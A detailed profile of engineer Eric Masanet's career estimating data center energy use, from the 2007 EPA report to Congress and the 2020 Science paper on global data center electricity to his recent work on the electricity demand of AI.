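# Eric Masanet: a career measuring the energy use of data centers

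## From Berkeley to Santa Barbara, and the 2007 report to Congress

Eric Masanet is an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who models how much energy and water industry and data centers use. A data center is a building or room that houses servers, storage drives and network equipment, along with their power and cooling systems. Little public data exists on how much these facilities consume, so legislators and researchers depend on estimates, which Masanet has worked on since 2006. He co-led a 2007 study for the US Congress, was lead author of a 2020 paper in *Science* on the electricity use of the world's data centers, and testified to Congress in 2026 on the electricity artificial intelligence requires.

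Masanet came to the subject through manufacturing. Northwestern Engineering's faculty directory page, *Eric Masanet*, lists three degrees in mechanical engineering: a bachelor's from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, a master's from Northwestern University and a doctorate from UC Berkeley with an emphasis in sustainable manufacturing. Masanet worked in product design before turning to research, according to *Insights from Dr. Eric Masanet on Data Centers and Sustainability*, an interview with the Bren School in Santa Barbara, where Masanet now teaches. Masanet then held a postdoctoral post in UC Berkeley's Consortium on Green Design and Manufacturing, researching the design of products for recycling and the environmental management of electronics supply chains, according to a biography on nanoHUB.

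From 2004 to 2012, Masanet was a research scientist and deputy head of the International Energy Studies Group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), which the University of California manages for the US Department of Energy. Those dates come from *Eric Masanet*, a biography from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE). Data centers were only part of his work. His publications listed in Berkeley Lab's *Eric Masanet* include a 2010 paper on how the design and location of data centers affect their electricity use, a 2011 study of energy savings in dairy processing, and a 2012 study of greenhouse gases from cellulosic ethanol.

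Masanet was then an associate professor at Northwestern from 2012 to 2019. During those years, he spent a sabbatical in Paris leading the Energy Demand Technology Unit of the International Energy Agency, the intergovernmental body that analyzes energy supply and use (Northwestern Engineering, *Masanet Uses Sabbatical to Combat Climate Change*, 2016). The unit covered industry, transport and buildings.

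Masanet moved to Santa Barbara around 2019. Some time after January 2018, UC Santa Barbara was still looking for someone to fill the last of four endowed chairs in sustainable manufacturing, the one at its Bren School of Environmental Science & Management. Masanet holds that chair, the Mellichamp Chair in Sustainability Science for Emerging Technologies. He also leads the Industrial Sustainability Analysis Laboratory and remains a faculty scientist at Berkeley Lab, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Eric Masanet*.

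Masanet has also served as Senior Industrial Advisor at the US Department of Energy and as a lead author in the sixth assessment cycle of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, according to Carnegie Mellon University's 2025 biography, *Eric Masanet*. In 2026, the UCSB Marine Science Institute announced in *UCSB Professor to Co-Author IPCC's Seventh Climate Mitigation Report* that Masanet is returning to the chapter on demand and services for the seventh assessment.

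### The study for Congress

In 2006 Congress passed Public Law 109-431, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 180 days to report on the growth and energy consumption of data centers in government and business. The EPA chose a team led by Berkeley Lab, and Masanet became its co-leader because of a background in industrial efficiency. That background was relevant because a data center can use more than 40 times as much energy per square foot as a conventional office building, so large data centers resemble factories more than offices.

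The report was long and had sixteen authors. Nine were from Berkeley Lab: Richard Brown, Masanet, Bruce Nordman, Bill Tschudi, Arman Shehabi, John Stanley, Jonathan Koomey, Dale Sartor and Peter Chan. The others were Joe Loper and Steve Capana of the Alliance to Save Energy; Bruce Hedman, Rebecca Duff and Evan Haines of the consultancy ICF; Danielle Sass of ERG; and Andrew Fanara of the EPA. About 130 people attended a public workshop in February 2007, and more than 50 organizations and individuals commented on the draft.

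Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007), in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, traced the path of electricity through a data center. Power from the grid first reaches an uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that keeps the equipment running during outages. This system converts the power to direct current to charge the batteries, then back to alternating current. A distribution unit sends it to the racks. Inside each server, a power supply converts it to low-voltage direct current, and voltage regulators adjust that for the processor. Each conversion loses energy. In a typical server of the time, with a peak draw of 251 watts, the power supply lost 38 watts, while the processor used 80. All of the electricity ends up as heat, and chillers, pumps and fans use more electricity to remove it.

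A data center's IT electricity is the electricity its computing equipment uses. The rest, for cooling and power losses, is overhead. The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data center's total electricity use divided by its IT electricity. A data center that uses 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, including 5 million for computing equipment, has a PUE of 2.0. A data center with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

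For the national total, Brown and colleagues built a bottom-up model, meaning an estimate that starts from a count of installed equipment. In outline:

Total electricity = PUE × the sum, over all types of equipment, of (units installed × electricity per unit per year)

Koomey had already done much of the work on servers. He had combined counts of installed servers from the market research firm IDC with the power draw of the most popular models in three price classes: volume servers (under $25,000), mid-range servers, and high-end servers (over $500,000). The team extended the figures to 2006, divided the servers among five kinds of space, from closets to large dedicated buildings, and added storage and network equipment. The results are in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours.

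| Equipment, United States, 2006 | Installed | Kilowatt-hours per unit per year | TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume servers | 10.6 million | 1,969 | 20.9 |
| Mid-range servers | 367,000 | 5,917 | 2.2 |
| High-end servers | 21,000 | 71,509 | 1.5 |
| External storage | | | 3.2 |
| Network equipment | | | 3.0 |
| Power delivery and cooling, at a PUE of 2.0 | | | 30.7 |
| Total | | | 61.4 |

That total was about 1.5 percent of US electricity use and cost about $4.5 billion. It was more than double the 28.2 TWh that the same method gave for 2000. Cheap volume servers accounted for most of the growth in IT electricity use.

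Half of the estimated national total depended on a single ratio, a PUE of 2.0, which came from Berkeley Lab's measurements at 22 data centers, most of them on the West Coast. The team applied it to every server in the country, including those in office closets. Changing the ratio by 0.1 moves the total by about 3 TWh, as much as all the network equipment used. The estimate for network equipment was based on conversations with industry experts, who suggested eight watts per port, and the estimate for storage was based on one data set. IDC's counts left out the custom servers that companies such as Google built for themselves. Brown and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations and described the estimates as preliminary.

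### Five versions of 2011

The team then ran the model forward to 2011. They stopped there because IDC's shipment forecasts went no further, and because they thought a longer forecast of such a fast-changing sector would be less accurate. One baseline projection extended the growth of 2000 to 2006 unchanged, and a second included the efficiency gains already under way. Three more projections estimated what further effort could save.

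| Scenario | Servers replaced by one, by 2011 | "Energy-efficient" share of new volume servers | PUE by 2011 | TWh in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trends | Past growth continues | Past growth continues | 2.0 | 124.5 |
| Current efficiency trends | 1.08 | 5%, rising to 15% | 1.9 | 107.4 |
| Improved operation | 1.08 | 5%, rising to 15% | 1.7 | 84.0 |
| Best practice | 2 | 100% | 1.5 | 47.7 |
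| State of the art | 5 | 100% | 1.4 | 33.6 |

The second column excludes server closets, where the team expected less consolidation. The PUE in the last two rows is for the most efficient class of data center, and smaller rooms improve less.

Consolidation matters so much here because a typical volume server ran at 5 to 15 percent of its capacity but drew 60 to 90 percent of its maximum power. Virtualization lets one physical machine do the work of several, so operators can remove the idle machines and keep one busier server that uses only a little more power. The "improved operation" scenario needed almost no new equipment. Operators would switch on existing power-saving features, which only about 10 percent of the relevant servers used, remove dead servers and manage airflow better. The lower PUE alone accounts for roughly half of the scenario's 23 TWh saving relative to current trends.

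With best practice, the country's data centers would have used less electricity in 2011 than in 2006. Brown and colleagues presented these three scenarios as technical potential, not as predictions. The improved-operation scenario is already 12 TWh below current trends in 2007, the year the report came out, a saving no real program could have achieved. The baseline of 107.4 TWh was the closest to a forecast.

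### What Koomey found in 2011

Four years later, *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey, 2011), a study for *The New York Times*, estimated that US data centers had used between 67.1 and 85.6 TWh in 2010. The 2007 projections for that year were 95.5 TWh under current efficiency trends and 109.3 TWh under historical trends. Estimated use was therefore about 10 to 30 percent below the current-trends projection. At the middle of the range, use had grown by about 36 percent from 2005 to 2010, after doubling in the previous five years.

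The main error was in the number of servers. In 2007 IDC expected 15.4 million volume servers in the United States by 2010. Koomey later put the number at 11.5 million, using newer IDC data that he adjusted for actual shipments. The 2007 forecast had made too little allowance for virtualization and none for the 2008 financial crisis. PUE fell roughly as the team had assumed, and Koomey used 1.92 for the upper estimate and 1.83 for the lower. Both estimates use the same server count and differ mainly in whether each server's electricity use kept growing after 2005 or stayed flat.

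Koomey attributed the shortfall mainly to the smaller number of servers "rather than the efficiency improvements anticipated in the report to Congress". But these explanations overlap, because virtualization, one of the efficiency measures in the 2007 scenarios, works by reducing the number of servers. Koomey's data do not show how much of the reduction came from virtualization and how much from the recession, so it is unclear from them whether the industry became more efficient or simply bought less.

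The check was not fully independent either. Koomey co-wrote the 2007 report and took the ratios of storage and network electricity to server electricity from its projections, so the check tested only the server and overhead parts of the forecast. A later Berkeley Lab analysis supports the same conclusion, though. In *Surprise!*, Koomey quoted its growth rates as 24 percent for 2005 to 2010 and about 4 percent for 2010 to 2014, when use reached 70 TWh. That implies about 67 TWh in 2010, at the bottom of Koomey's range. The equipment-counting method therefore held up reasonably well, but the purchased forecast of future equipment did not.

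Koomey had a longer history with forecasts of this kind. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet and the computers attached to it would eventually use half of US electricity. Before working with Masanet, Koomey and several other co-authors responded with studies of office equipment, network equipment and data centers in Silicon Valley. In 2011 Koomey still described the *Forbes* claims as "erroneous in every important respect".

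Five members of the 2007 team, Masanet, Brown, Shehabi, Koomey and Nordman, published another paper on the energy use and efficiency potential of US data centers in 2011. Shehabi, who works at Berkeley Lab, has been Masanet's most constant collaborator on the subject. Nuoa Lei, then at Northwestern, and Sarah Smith of Berkeley Lab joined Masanet, Shehabi and Koomey on the 2020 paper in *Science*.

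### A study of cloud software, with money from Google

The obvious remedy for idle servers in closets and back rooms was to move their work into large, well-run data centers. In 2013 Masanet, by then at Northwestern, and Berkeley Lab estimated what that would save. According to Berkeley Lab, Google approached the laboratory about the six-month project and paid for it. Masanet was lead author, Lavanya Ramakrishnan was principal investigator and led the development of the public model, and Shehabi led the laboratory's part of the analysis. The other authors were Jiaqi Liang, XiaoHui Ma and Benjamin Walker, graduate students at Northwestern, and Valerie Hendrix and Pradeep Mantha of Berkeley Lab.

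Masanet, Liang and colleagues (2013), in *The Energy Efficiency Potential of Cloud-Based Software*, considered three kinds of business software: email, office programs such as word processors and spreadsheets, and databases for managing customers. From census data, they estimated that 86.7 million US workers used computers, and therefore email, and that 58.9 million of them used office programs. They used market data from software vendors to estimate that 8 million used customer databases. They then estimated how many servers supported these workers and what kinds of rooms the servers were in, and compared this with a scenario in which all three applications ran in the cloud throughout the United States. The accounting covered data centers, networks and the workers' own devices, including the energy needed to manufacture the equipment.

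The total fell from 373 petajoules a year to 47, or by as much as 87 percent. These figures are for primary energy, which includes all the energy in the fuel that power plants burn, not just the electricity they deliver. The saving of 326 petajoules corresponds to about 23 TWh of electricity, roughly what Los Angeles used in a year.

Nearly all of the reduction came from using fewer servers. About 4.9 million servers gave way to some 84,000 larger ones, which cuts the power that servers draw about thirtyfold. Better cooling and power delivery then roughly halved what was left, since the authors assumed a PUE of 1.1 in the cloud and 2.5 in a server closet. The 2007 report had used 2.0 for closets and large data centers alike. The result depends heavily on how many workers one server in a small office supports and how many spare machines that office keeps, which were among the things the authors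 knew least about. They singled out both in their sensitivity analysis, along with the power draw of volume servers, the PUE of closets and server rooms, and the share of small firms already using the cloud. They had to use European data for cloud adoption.

A saving of 23 TWh would be between a quarter and a third of the electricity US data centers used in 2010, by Koomey's estimate. That is a lot for three applications, but Masanet and colleagues called it a technical potential, an upper bound that ignores cost and every other obstacle to a complete switch. Google, which sells cloud email and office software, had a commercial interest in a large number. But the researchers put their model and all its inputs online, so anyone who doubted an assumption could change it and rerun the calculation.

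The study's 87 percent saving applies only to the three applications, and only if every business in the country moves them. The publicity was less precise. Google's *How green is the Internet?* put the possible saving at "87 percent of IT energy use" if all American office workers made the switch, and Berkeley Lab's own press release used similar words.

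## The 2020 estimate of the world's data center electricity

The 2013 study estimated what a move to the cloud could save. Much of that move took place over the next few years, but the best-known estimates of the world's data center electricity kept rising. In 2015 Andrae and Edler calculated that data centers had used about 200 TWh in 2010 and would use 539 TWh in 2018 and almost 3,000 TWh in 2030. Their worst case for 2030 was 7,933 TWh. In 2018 Belkhir and Elmeligi took an older estimate of 275 TWh for 2009 and applied a market research firm's growth rate of 10 percent a year, which gives roughly 650 TWh for 2018. *Energy consumption of data centers worldwide*, a 2019 comparison by Hintemann and Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute in Berlin, gives these figures. The press reported such numbers, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) quoted one headline about a "tsunami of data"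 that could take a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025.

### Why extrapolation overshoots

Both papers extrapolated, scaling up an older figure with an indicator of market growth. Andrae and Edler used internet traffic, and Belkhir and Elmeligi used investment in data centers. This method is quick and needs little data. In *How much energy do data centers really use?* (2020), Masanet and Lei wrote that bottom-up models rarely appear because they need so much data and time. They considered Koomey's 2011 study the most authoritative of the decade.

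A bottom-up model, like the one in the 2007 report, starts with the electricity used by the equipment and adds the overhead. By 2016, the Berkeley Lab researchers and their co-authors were also using a separate PUE for each type of data center, from office closets to the largest sites, and adjusting each server's electricity use for how busy it was.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 applications on 1,000 servers, each server using 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, at a PUE of 2.0, for a total of 4 million kilowatt-hours. Demand then grows sixfold, to 6,000 applications, but the company now runs five on each server and has moved them to a building with a PUE of 1.6. It needs only 1,200 servers, and the total is 3.84 million kilowatt-hours, slightly less than before. The bottom-up model captures the changes in applications per server and PUE because it has a separate term for each. Scaling electricity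 with demand would miss both and give 24 million kilowatt-hours.

Extrapolations usually allow for efficiency gains, but the analyst has to guess how large they will be. Andrae and Edler limited the gains to 5 percent a year from 2022 because they expected progress in chips to slow. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine (2022) found no explanation for the choice of 5 percent and noted that the sources behind it were online magazine articles. The guess strongly affects the result. If traffic grows by 23 percent a year, as in the forecast Andrae and Edler used, a 5 percent annual efficiency gain leaves electricity use doubling about every four and a half years.

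In early 2019, a year before Masanet's paper appeared, Andrae lowered the estimate of data center use in 2018 from 539 TWh to 211 TWh. He still expected use to reach 1,929 TWh by 2030.

Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) later graded the global studies by quality in *Data Centre Energy Use*. The seven they rated lowest all used extrapolation and averaged 1,013 TWh for 2023, while the eight they rated "high" averaged 335 TWh. The grades were their own judgment and they counted long extrapolations as a weakness, so this is not a blind test. Still, the gap is very large and in the direction the worked example suggests.

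### The American plateau

There was already evidence from the United States that computing could grow without much more electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2016) updated the 2007 report to Congress. Masanet was one of its ten authors, with Arman Shehabi, Sarah Smith, Dale Sartor, Richard Brown and Magnus Herrlin of Berkeley Lab, Jonathan Koomey of Stanford, Nathaniel Horner and Inês Azevedo of Carnegie Mellon, and William Lintner of the Department of Energy. The department paid for the work.

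Koomey quoted growth rates from this Berkeley Lab analysis, in which electricity use almost leveled off after 2010. The main change was that server shipments, which had grown by 15 percent a year in the early 2000s, grew by only 3 percent a year after 2010. Nearly all of that later growth went to hyperscale data centers, the very large, centrally run sites that cloud and internet companies typically own. Operators need fewer servers there because they keep each one busier. When Berkeley Lab (2016) announced the report, Smith explained that companies with smaller server rooms were also replacing perhaps five servers running at 10 percent of capacity with one running at closer to 50 percent.

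To measure the effect, Shehabi and colleagues modeled an industry that stopped saving energy in 2010. They held PUE, server utilization, the power servers draw at low load, and the power of drives and network ports at 2010 levels, but let chips, drives and networks keep getting faster or larger. This industry would have used over 600 TWh more during the decade. The figure shows how much energy the efficiency improvements saved, but not how much of it companies would have saved anyway to cut their bills.

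The report projected 73 TWh for 2020, but the plateau in US use ended sooner. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* summarizes a later Berkeley Lab count, in which US use held steady at around 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016, began rising in about 2017, and reached 76 TWh in 2018.

### The paper in *Science*

Masanet, Shehabi, Smith, Koomey and Lei, who was Masanet's doctoral student, then applied the method to data centers worldwide. They published *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* in *Science* on February 28, 2020. They estimated that the world's data centers had used 205 TWh in 2018, about 1 percent of the world's electricity. That was only 6 percent more than the 194 TWh they estimated for 2010.

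Demand had grown enormously in the meantime. The authors measured computing output in compute instances, a unit from the network company Cisco. A compute instance is one application or virtual machine running on a server. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, listed the main changes:

| Worldwide | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
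| Data center traffic | 11 times as much |
| Compute instances | 6.5 times as many |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Servers per compute instance | Down by a factor of 5 |
| Storage electricity per terabyte | Down by a factor of almost 10 |
| PUE | 25% lower |
| Total electricity | 6% more |

If total electricity use rose to 1.06 times its old level while the number of instances rose at least sixfold, electricity use per instance fell by at least 82 percent (1.06 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.18). With Koomey's multiple of 6.5, the fall is 84 percent, or about 20 percent a year for eight years. An instance is not a fixed amount of work, so this is a rougher measure than fuel per mile.

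Masanet and Lei gave three causes. Manufacturers made servers and storage drives more efficient. Virtualization let operators run many more applications on each machine. And most compute instances moved to large cloud and hyperscale data centers, which have much better cooling.

Servers' electricity use rose by about 25 percent, according to Inverse's *A digital backbone*, while the number of servers rose by 30 percent. The average server therefore used about as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010 but ran five times as many instances, which explains the savings in servers shown in the table.

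Improvements in cooling and power delivery were just as important in keeping the total flat. Inverse also reported a rise from 92 to 130 TWh as the total, but those numbers fit only IT electricity. Dividing the totals of 194 and 205 TWh by them gives a PUE of 2.1 in 2010 and 1.6 in 2018, which matches the 25 percent drop. The computing equipment therefore used about 41 percent more electricity, while the overhead fell from about 102 to 75 TWh. Had PUE stayed at 2.1, total use would have reached about 274 TWh in 2018.

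That kind of saving is limited because PUE cannot fall below 1.0. Dale Sartor of Berkeley Lab said at the time that many hyperscale sites were already about as efficient as they could be, according to Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use*.

The authors calculated that the efficiency measures then available could hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of demand, provided that industry and governments kept pushing for efficiency. Masanet expected demand to double within three to five years. In Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think*, he called for more effort "to avoid a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade."

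Masanet and his co-authors advised governments to strengthen efficiency standards such as ENERGY STAR, offer financial incentives and spread good practice. They also wanted better data collection, incentives to buy renewable power, and more money for research into new kinds of computing, storage and cooling.

The team put its spreadsheet model and data online, and Mytton and Ashtine later cited this as a good example of how to make results reproducible. The Department of Energy and two private donors, Leslie and Mac McQuown, supported the work. Google publicly celebrated the findings but had no part in the research or its funding, according to ITPro Today's *Climate fears about cloud computing have been vastly overstated*.

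### Aviation and Netflix

Masanet and Lei used the global estimate to test a popular claim that data centers emit as much carbon dioxide as the world's airlines, about 900 billion kilograms a year. Data centers used an estimated 205 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so generating each kilowatt-hour would have to emit about 4.4 kilograms for the claim to be true. An average coal plant emits only about one kilogram per kilowatt-hour. Even if every data center ran entirely on coal, total emissions would be less than a quarter of aviation's. The calculation covers only the electricity data centers use, not the manufacture of their equipment.

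Another claim was that watching half an hour of Netflix emits 1.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as driving almost four miles. The assumptions behind it implied that the data centers serving Netflix used around 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times the *Science* estimate for all the world's data centers.

Neither check establishes how much data centers or Netflix emit. Masanet and Lei thought no one could yet accurately estimate the emissions of the world's data centers, because hardly any operators disclosed where their sites were and what power they used.

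### Four pitfalls

In June 2021 Koomey and Masanet published "Does not compute", a commentary in the journal *Joule* on why estimates of the internet's energy use are so often wrong. UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* describes four common errors.

- **Oversimplifying.** Analysts leave out something important, often because companies keep the data secret. A model that underestimates efficiency gains will overestimate growth.
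- **Treating traffic as energy.** Networks use most of their electricity whether or not much data is moving. Masanet compared them to a train, which needs little more energy when twice as many people board.
- **Projecting too far ahead.** Technology and habits change too fast for forecasts to hold beyond a few years. Earlier forecasters missed the scale of virtualization and the move to the cloud.
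- **Generalizing from one part.** Many cloud companies' electricity use grew rapidly in the 2010s, but traditional data centers shrank at the same time, so the cloud companies' growth rate was wrong for the sector as a whole.

The pandemic tested the point about traffic. Mytton and Ashtine cite data from telecom operators such as Telefónica, whose network electricity use did not rise in step with the sudden jump in traffic when people began working from home. This is good evidence about the short run. Over several years, operators add equipment to carry more traffic, and their electricity use then depends on how fast efficiency improves, as Koomey (2021) acknowledged in *Our new article published today in Joule*.

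The commentary had no outside funding, though Masanet was receiving research money from Amazon at the time, according to Deccan Herald's *The internet eats up less energy than you might think*. Masanet said the criticism also applied to the authors: "We've encountered these pitfalls in our own work." The 2007 report's reliance on a purchased server forecast was arguably an example.

### The rival estimate from Berlin

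Some of the higher estimates came from bottom-up modeling rather than extrapolation. Hintemann and Hinterholzer built a bottom-up model and estimated that the world's data centers used 287 TWh in 2015 and 350 TWh in 2017. Hintemann (2020), in *Data centers 2018. Efficiency gains are not enough*, reported that use in Germany rose by another 6 percent in 2018. Mytton, in *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, cites the same publication for a global figure of 400 TWh in 2020, against 196 TWh from the *Science* model, and calls these the only two credible estimates. The year of the 400 TWh figure is slightly uncertain, because Mytton and Ashtine list Hintemann's estimates as covering 2010 to 2018, but the figure is about twice that of the *Science* model for either 2018 or 2020.

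The two groups mostly disagree about growth. Hintemann and Hinterholzer's figures imply about 220 TWh in 2010, not far from the 194 TWh in *Science*. Their figure for 2017 is nearly 60 percent higher than their figure for 2010.

Cryptocurrency mining explains some of this difference, because the Borderstep figures include it and the *Science* paper leaves it out. But Hintemann and Hinterholzer estimate that Bitcoin mining's electricity use grew by a little over 30 TWh between the start of 2017 and the end of 2018. That is about a fifth of the roughly 145 TWh gap between their 2017 figure and the *Science* figure for 2018. Their data center estimate had also risen by about 30 percent by 2015, before Bitcoin mining surged.

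A larger part probably comes from where each group looked. The Borderstep model describes Germany in detail, but Kamiya and Coroamă point out that Germany has only about 5 percent of the world's data centers. It also had hardly any hyperscale sites, so scaling up from Germany could easily understate the savings from the shift to hyperscale elsewhere.

The groups also made different assumptions about servers. Hintemann and Hinterholzer of Borderstep compared their model with the American one of 2016, which was similar in structure. Shehabi and colleagues had assumed in the American model that a server's maximum power stayed constant. Hintemann and Hinterholzer assumed that it rose, because buyers were choosing servers with more memory and processors. They cited European studies in support, but did not settle whether the difference was real or came only from the models.

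Later evidence favors the lower estimate. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, Malmodin and colleagues collected data from operators of about half the world's data centers and estimated that data centers used around 200 TWh in 2020. Kamiya and Coroamă drew on their own review and the accounts of 60 large operators to estimate use in 2023 at 300 to 380 TWh, excluding cryptocurrency. If data centers had already used 400 TWh in 2020, their use would have grown little or not at all over the next three years, even allowing for some cryptocurrency mining in the 2020 figure, which is hard to believe because the largest operators were expanding quickly.

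Mytton had one reason to think the *Science* figure was too low. A 2017 European study projected that data centers in the European Union alone would use 104 TWh in 2020. That projection was probably too high, since Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that data centers in Europe used only 55 to 80 TWh in 2023.

Mytton and Ashtine collected 258 estimates from 46 publications. The global figures ranged from 189 to 273 TWh for 2010 and from 196 to 1,200 TWh for 2020. The 21 estimates for 2020 had a median of 299 TWh, and the *Science* model's was the lowest. Many of the estimates are related, so counting them cannot settle which is right. Andrae and Edler adapted growth scenarios from a 2013 paper that Andrae had co-written, and the Shift Project, a French think tank, used their method in 2019. Bottom-up models also share sources. Of the 46 publications, 43 percent cited the market research firm IDC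 and 30 percent cited Cisco, often for data that other researchers can no longer obtain. Mytton and Ashtine declined to say which estimate was best.

The aviation check still holds at 400 TWh, because generating each kilowatt-hour would have to emit 2.25 kilograms of carbon dioxide, more than twice a coal plant's rate. The Netflix check is weaker at that total, because 370 TWh would be more than nine-tenths of the world's use, which is absurd but no longer arithmetically impossible.

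The *Science* model was less accurate as a forecast. Based on the trends of the time, it projected about 210 TWh for 2023, but Kamiya and Coroamă's range is 43 to 81 percent higher. The 205 TWh figure therefore describes 2018, near the end of an unusually efficient decade, and is no guide to present use. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton argues that the decade's largest source of savings, the move from inefficient company server rooms to the cloud, is no longer available because AI companies build in hyperscale data centers from the start.

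## AI's electricity demand and the case for public data

In the Bren School interview, Masanet divides the history of data centers into three periods. In the first, from the 1990s to 2010, the internet spread quickly and operators paid little attention to efficiency. From 2010 to 2018, companies moved their computing into the cloud, and data centers' electricity use barely rose. AI defines the third period. In 2020 Masanet and his co-authors were correcting estimates that were far too high, but since 2024 he has mainly argued that analysts cannot say with confidence how much electricity AI will need, because operators publish too little about their data centers.

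Most AI work runs on accelerated servers, which contain graphics or other specialized processors. Masanet told the Bren School that an AI server can draw up to ten times the power of a standard one, and that companies are installing them on an unprecedented scale. Companies use these servers first for training, which adjusts a model's parameters to fit a large dataset, and then for inference, in which the trained model responds to requests. Inference takes far less computing per task than training, but it continues for as long as the model is in use.

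Individual data centers have grown too. In *The Carbon Cost of the Internet*, a talk to the Massachusetts Climate Action Network, Masanet (2026) gave a Facebook site in Virginia as an example of a large data center before the AI boom. It drew a little over 70 megawatts, about as much as 50,000 homes. A large data center now draws 1,000 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use 8.8 TWh, so nine of them would use about as much as all US data centers did in 2018.

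### Growth since 2018

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* is Berkeley Lab's successor to the reports of 2007 and 2016. Masanet wrote it with Arman Shehabi, Sarah Smith, Alex Hubbard, Alex Newkirk, Nuoa Lei, M. A. Siddik, Billie Holecek, Jonathan Koomey and Dale Sartor. They estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, not counting cryptocurrency mining. The Congressional Research Service still used that figure in *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

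| United States | TWh | Share of national electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76 | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 176 | 4.4% |
| 2028, range in the 2024 report | 325 to 580 | 6.7 to 12.0% |
| 2030, main case in the 2026 update | 649 | 11.8% |

The Bren School gives the 2018 share as 1.8 percent, but 76 TWh is 1.9 percent of a national total of roughly 4,000 TWh.

The last row comes from a newer Berkeley Lab report by Smith, Shehabi and colleagues, which puts the range for 2030 at 9.5 to 15.3 percent of US electricity. They calculated this range from planned equipment shipments. It warrants caution because the 2007 forecast relied on the same kind of data and proved wrong.

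*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026) reports that data centers worldwide used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. That is more than twice Masanet's estimate for 2018. The IEA now expects use to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, a projection also reported in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

AI still accounted for the smaller part of data centers' electricity use when this growth began. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet cite IEA estimates that data centers used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that accelerated servers running AI accounted for about 15 percent of that. AI therefore used roughly 0.2 percent of the world's electricity, much less than the 2 percent used by laptops, phones and other personal devices.

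### What a model of AI needs

In 2024 Masanet, Lei and Koomey published a commentary in *Joule*, "To better understand AI's growing energy use, analysts need a data revolution". They wanted to keep using bottom-up models, which had worked well for the cloud, but lacked the data to build good ones for AI.

An estimate of AI's electricity use should count only accelerated servers that are switched on, not those in warehouses. Each server's electricity use depends on how busy it is and how much power it draws at that load, which can be well below the maximum on its label. Overhead varies with the climate and the cooling system, so the analyst also has to know where the servers are.

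Estimates of AI's electricity use that start from the same sales data can differ widely, depending on what they assume about how many servers are running and how much power they draw. Suppose manufacturers have shipped a million AI servers, each rated at 10 kilowatts. An analyst who assumes that all of them run at full power all year, at a PUE of 1.2, gets 105 TWh. If a tenth of the servers are still waiting for a building and the rest average 60 percent of their rated power, the true figure is 57 TWh.

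Masanet, Lei and Koomey warned that without better data, analysts may have to take shortcuts that are "more uncertain, less explanatory, less defensible" (quoted in Koomey 2024, *Our new article in Joule*). Even if an estimate scaled up from investment or chip sales gets the total right, it does not show whether growth came from more servers, busier servers or worse cooling, so a government cannot tell from it which policy would help.

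The three authors cited cryptocurrency mining as a warning. Mining grew moderately for years, then its electricity demand rose rapidly and strained some local grids while analysts were still struggling to measure it. The authors thought AI could grow much more than mining had.

Estimates of the electricity used by a single AI query have a related problem, which Masanet explained in the Massachusetts talk by comparing them to estimates of a bus's emissions. Emissions per passenger-kilometer depend on the fuel, the engine's efficiency, the number of passengers and whether the analyst includes building the bus, so two careful people can get very different answers. A per-query figure is likewise a total divided by a number of queries, and outsiders seldom know either.

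### Why Koomey and Masanet prefer scenarios

*Understanding AI Energy Use* appeared online on May 1, 2026, but its estimates of electricity use stop at 2024. Koomey and Masanet separate three kinds of effect. The first is the electricity AI uses for training, inference, and the associated cooling and power supply. The second comes from applying AI to activities that use or produce energy. AI could help a grid operator manage batteries or cut waste in a factory, but it could also make oil and gas cheaper to extract. The third is AI's effect on the whole economy, through new materials, faster growth, or changes in work.

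The order runs from best understood to least understood, and probably also from smallest to largest. Koomey and Masanet think it is impossible to know in advance whether energy use will rise or fall on net in the long run. They want researchers to measure energy use before and after companies introduce an AI system, which would provide some evidence on the second kind.

AI's electricity demand is hard to forecast. Koomey and Masanet list five factors that will determine it: demand for AI services, the efficiency of computing, the efficiency of cooling and power delivery, limits on how fast companies can build, and government policy. Demand for AI services depends on whether businesses earn enough from AI to keep paying for it. Shortages of chips or backup generators could slow construction. Policy has so far dealt mostly with buildings and power supplies, because it is hard to compare computing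 efficiency across data centers.

Efficiency gains kept data center electricity use flat in the 2010s. Computing per kilowatt-hour at peak output doubled about every 1.6 years before 2000 and about every 2.6 years afterwards. The slower rate is still an improvement of 31 percent a year. At that rate, electricity use stays flat if demand for computing also grows by 31 percent a year, but rises by about 53 percent a year if demand doubles annually. Koomey and Masanet see plenty of room for further gains from better software, new chip designs and processors built for particular tasks. They also point out that early in the AI boom, companies bought whatever hardware they could get, then turned to efficiency once shortages began to hold them back. Companies had made a similar shift after data center electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005.

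A common objection is that efficiency will not help because of the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology becomes cheaper to use, so people use it more and total energy use rises. Koomey and Masanet reply that AI's electricity use is growing because a new technology is spreading quickly, not because efficiency has improved.

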